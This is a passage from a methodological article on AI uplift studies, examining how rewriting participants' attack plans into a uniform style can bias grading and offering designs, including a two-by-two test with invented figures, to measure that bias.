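McCaslin and colleagues warn that control participants in uplift studies may use commercial AI tools after hours. A rewriter that corrects errors contaminates the control arm in the same way, except that the study team causes the contamination and it affects every control plan.

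A rewriter that corrects errors can shrink the measured uplift even if it treats every plan alike. If control plans contain six errors on average and model-arm plans three, correcting one error in five removes 1.2 errors from each control plan and 0.6 from each model-arm plan, which narrows the gap from 3 errors to 2.4.

A team can test whether the rewriter corrects submissions by using harmless plans, such as ones for building a greenhouse or setting up a routine teaching experiment. The team adds known mistakes and omissions to the plans, runs the rewriter and counts how many it repairs. In the real study, the checkers count the rewriter's corrections in each arm.

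### When the rewriter loses detail or doubt

Rewriters also leave out details, which can lower the model arm's grades more if its plans contain more of them. A simple script can compare the numbers, units and named items in each original with those in its rewrite, and the checkers can look at the mismatches. As with corrections, the difference in omissions between the arms matters most.

Changes in certainty are harder to see. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the study's scientific and medical tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific tasks, four of the five models raised it in 50 to 75% of the least certain original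 texts.

Rewriting all submissions in one style could reduce measured uplift. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, control participants expressed confidence less often than the model arm, so a rewriter may remove more expressions of doubt from their plans. Those plans would then sound more confident than the participants were, and graders might score them higher. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output repeatedly, most of the change in scientific texts came in the first pass. A chatbot has often already written or edited the model arm's text, which is another reason to expect the control arm's plans to change more.

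Better instructions help only partly. Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty reduced the share of changed paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. It also made increases and decreases about equally common, which matters more for an average than for any single plan. Always choosing the most probable next word, which a team might prefer because it makes results easier to reproduce, increased the distortion in every model.

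Belem and colleagues measured the change by showing people the original and the paraphrase as Text A and Text B, in random order, and asking which sounded more certain on a five-point scale. The raters agreed only weakly, so a team needs several judgments per pair. The language model GPT-5.4-mini matched the consensus better than the average rater did, but a team would first have to validate any model it runs on its own computers.

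### When the outline still gives the arm away

A rewriter that preserves content keeps the sequence of steps, the choice of tools and the round-number timelines, which were among the cues Liu's reviewers used. Changing them would change what the graders are supposed to score. Rewriting therefore can't make the arms look identical if the model gives many participants the same plan.

The separate guessing panel described earlier can measure how much recognition remains after rewriting. Half the panel reads originals and the other half reads rewrites, and no one sees both versions of a plan. A team also needs to check that rewriting preserved the meaning. *PersonaFactory* (2026), which rewrites user messages in different personal styles, includes both kinds of check. Its human raters judge whether the meaning survived, and in another part of the study they say whether a person or a model wrote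 each text and how confident they are.

Detectors are less useful at this stage because they may flag both arms. They can flag human writing that a model has only polished, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) also shows. The team could instead train a simple classifier to separate the two arms' rewrites and test it on unseen plans. It could also take a sensible precaution from *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* and never use the same model to rewrite a text and classify it.

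The recognition rates also help to interpret a change in uplift. Suppose the average of the panel's two Bang indices falls from 0.40 for the originals to 0.10 for the rewrites, and the graders would have recognised the arms as well as the panel did. If the belief effect is 0.8 points, the top of the rough range from clinical trials, less unblinding would lower the measured uplift by 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 points. If uplift fell by 0.5 points, something else would have to explain the other 0.26.

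### A two-by-two test of rewriting

A team can measure how rewriting affects the result by having graders score the original and rewritten versions of the plans from both arms. This gives a two-by-two design, with study arm and version as the factors. The following averages are invented.

| Version | Model arm | Control arm | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewrites | 5.8 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

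Rewriting halves the uplift, so the gap would no longer reach the one-point threshold in Amazon's rule. The four averages aren't enough to determine how much of the original uplift was style bias. The model arm's loss of 0.2 could come from lost style credit, lost detail, or both, and the control arm's gain of 0.3 could come from better presentation, corrected errors, or both.

| Explanation | Style credit that favoured the model arm in the originals | Rewriter's net help to the control arm | Uplift in content |
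|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting removed style bias only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Some of each | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The rewriter changed content only | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Graders had marked down the model arm's style | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Style credit here includes the effect of graders' beliefs about the study arm, their preference for a certain style, and the credit that clearer writing earns. The rewriter's net help is what it adds to the control arm's content minus what it adds to the model arm's, so detail lost from the model arm increases it. The drop of 0.5 is the sum of the two middle columns, so it isn't enough to work out the value of each.

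Grading a third version of each plan can separate the effect of style from the effect of the rewriter's changes to content. Specialists restore the original content in the rewrites, including the mistakes that the rewriter fixed and the doubts that it removed, while keeping the same plain style. New graders then score these restored plans. If the restored plans average 5.9 in the AI arm and 5.2 in the control arm, the uplift in content is 0.7. Style then accounts for the 0.3 drop in uplift from the originals to the restored plans, and the rewriter's changes to content account for the further 0.2 drop from the restored plans to the rewrites.

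This calculation assumes that credit for style and credit for content simply add up. It also depends on specialists finding everything the rewriter changed. If they miss corrections in the control plans, the restored versions will be too good and the result will still understate uplift. Restoring every plan takes a lot of specialist time, so a large study could restore only a random sample.

Each grader should read only originals or only rewrites, because graders who read the originals would learn cues to the study arm. Every grader should also score equal numbers of plans from both arms, so that a lenient panel raises both average scores by the same amount and the difference between them doesn't change.

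The test needs many plans. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of two points and the scores for two versions of a plan correlate at 0.8. With 50 plans per arm, the 95% interval around a drop of 0.5 runs from about 0 to 1.0. With 350 per arm, it runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. A small study could use the design to look for large problems with its rewriter but could not measure style bias precisely.

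### Whether polish counts as uplift

Even with a perfect rewriter, people would disagree about whether the result before or after rewriting is the right one. Some would say the 0.5 points that rewriting removed were bias, and others would say at least some of them were a benefit of using the model.

A study could reasonably count polish as uplift, because a real attacker with a chatbot would have the polished plan and whatever advantage its clarity brings. Gupta and colleagues include clarity in one of their own criteria, which is whether the model instructs as accurately, clearly and deeply as an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Rewriting also changes the baseline, because a control participant with only public tools has no rewriter. Comparing two sets of rewritten plans therefore measures what the model adds beyond having a model edit the text, which is smaller than the uplift over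 public tools.

The argument against counting better prose as uplift is that a written plan is only evidence of what a person could do. If a novice understands the steps equally well whether the plan is clumsy or polished, smoother sentences don't make an attack more likely to succeed. On this view, control participants lose points in the study for clumsy prose that wouldn't hinder them in a real attack.

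The disagreement is partly about what counts as polish. Ordering steps correctly and stating their dependencies are part of planning, so a rewriter should leave them alone. Correct grammar and smooth sentences are presentation. Explicitness, such as stating a duration that a specialist would take for granted, falls between the two. Amazon's rule on bare bullet points concerned explicitness.

A grader's suspicion doesn't help an attacker, so neither side of this dispute counts belief effects as uplift. But rewriting removes earned clarity as well as belief effects, so a team that counts clarity as uplift would overcorrect by using it. That team could instead estimate the belief effect with a label experiment and leave the style unchanged.

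A team should decide before grading whether clarity counts toward the score and explain how that choice fits the threat it is studying. If the threat is unclear, the team can report uplift for both the original and rewritten submissions. If uplift reaches a safety threshold only in the originals, a cautious developer would act as if the threshold had been reached until it knows why the results differ.

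### Outcomes that leave less room for style

Some studies avoid the need to rewrite submissions by grading them against an answer key, as Zhang and colleagues did for most of their tasks, so that writing style can't affect the score. But this limits a study to questions with known answers, and knowing the answers is different from putting a plan together. Participants can also find fixed questions online. A few participants in that study found questions from two public benchmarks this way, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early.

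Structured forms are a compromise that leaves little prose to rewrite. Participants enter one material, quantity or duration at a time instead of describing a whole stage, and the grader marks each entry right, wrong or missing. But a detailed form also shows participants what a plan should contain, which may help the control arm more, since the other arm would have gotten the missing headings from a chatbot anyway.

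Laboratory results are the least affected by writing style, but they are expensive and may show little when the work is hard. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, so few participants completed the core tasks that the main comparison had little statistical power. The researchers recovered some information by tracking 22 intermediate steps, and the model arm had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. A team can record such steps without grading any text. Laboratory work must also be safe, so a study can test only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task.

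In the 2024 study, all the research ideas were rewritten in one style before review, and reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and write a short paper about the result. Blind reviewers then scored the papers, and the human ideas scored higher than the AI ones on many measures. Normalization therefore did not make judgments of the proposals a reliable guide to the results. However, 43 projects is a small sample, and each outcome also depended on the skill of the person doing the work.

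Nobody can carry out an attack plan to test it, but staff can check parts of it, such as whether the listed costs total less than the scenario's budget and whether the cited sources exist. Graders' taste in prose can't cause a gap between the study arms on these items.
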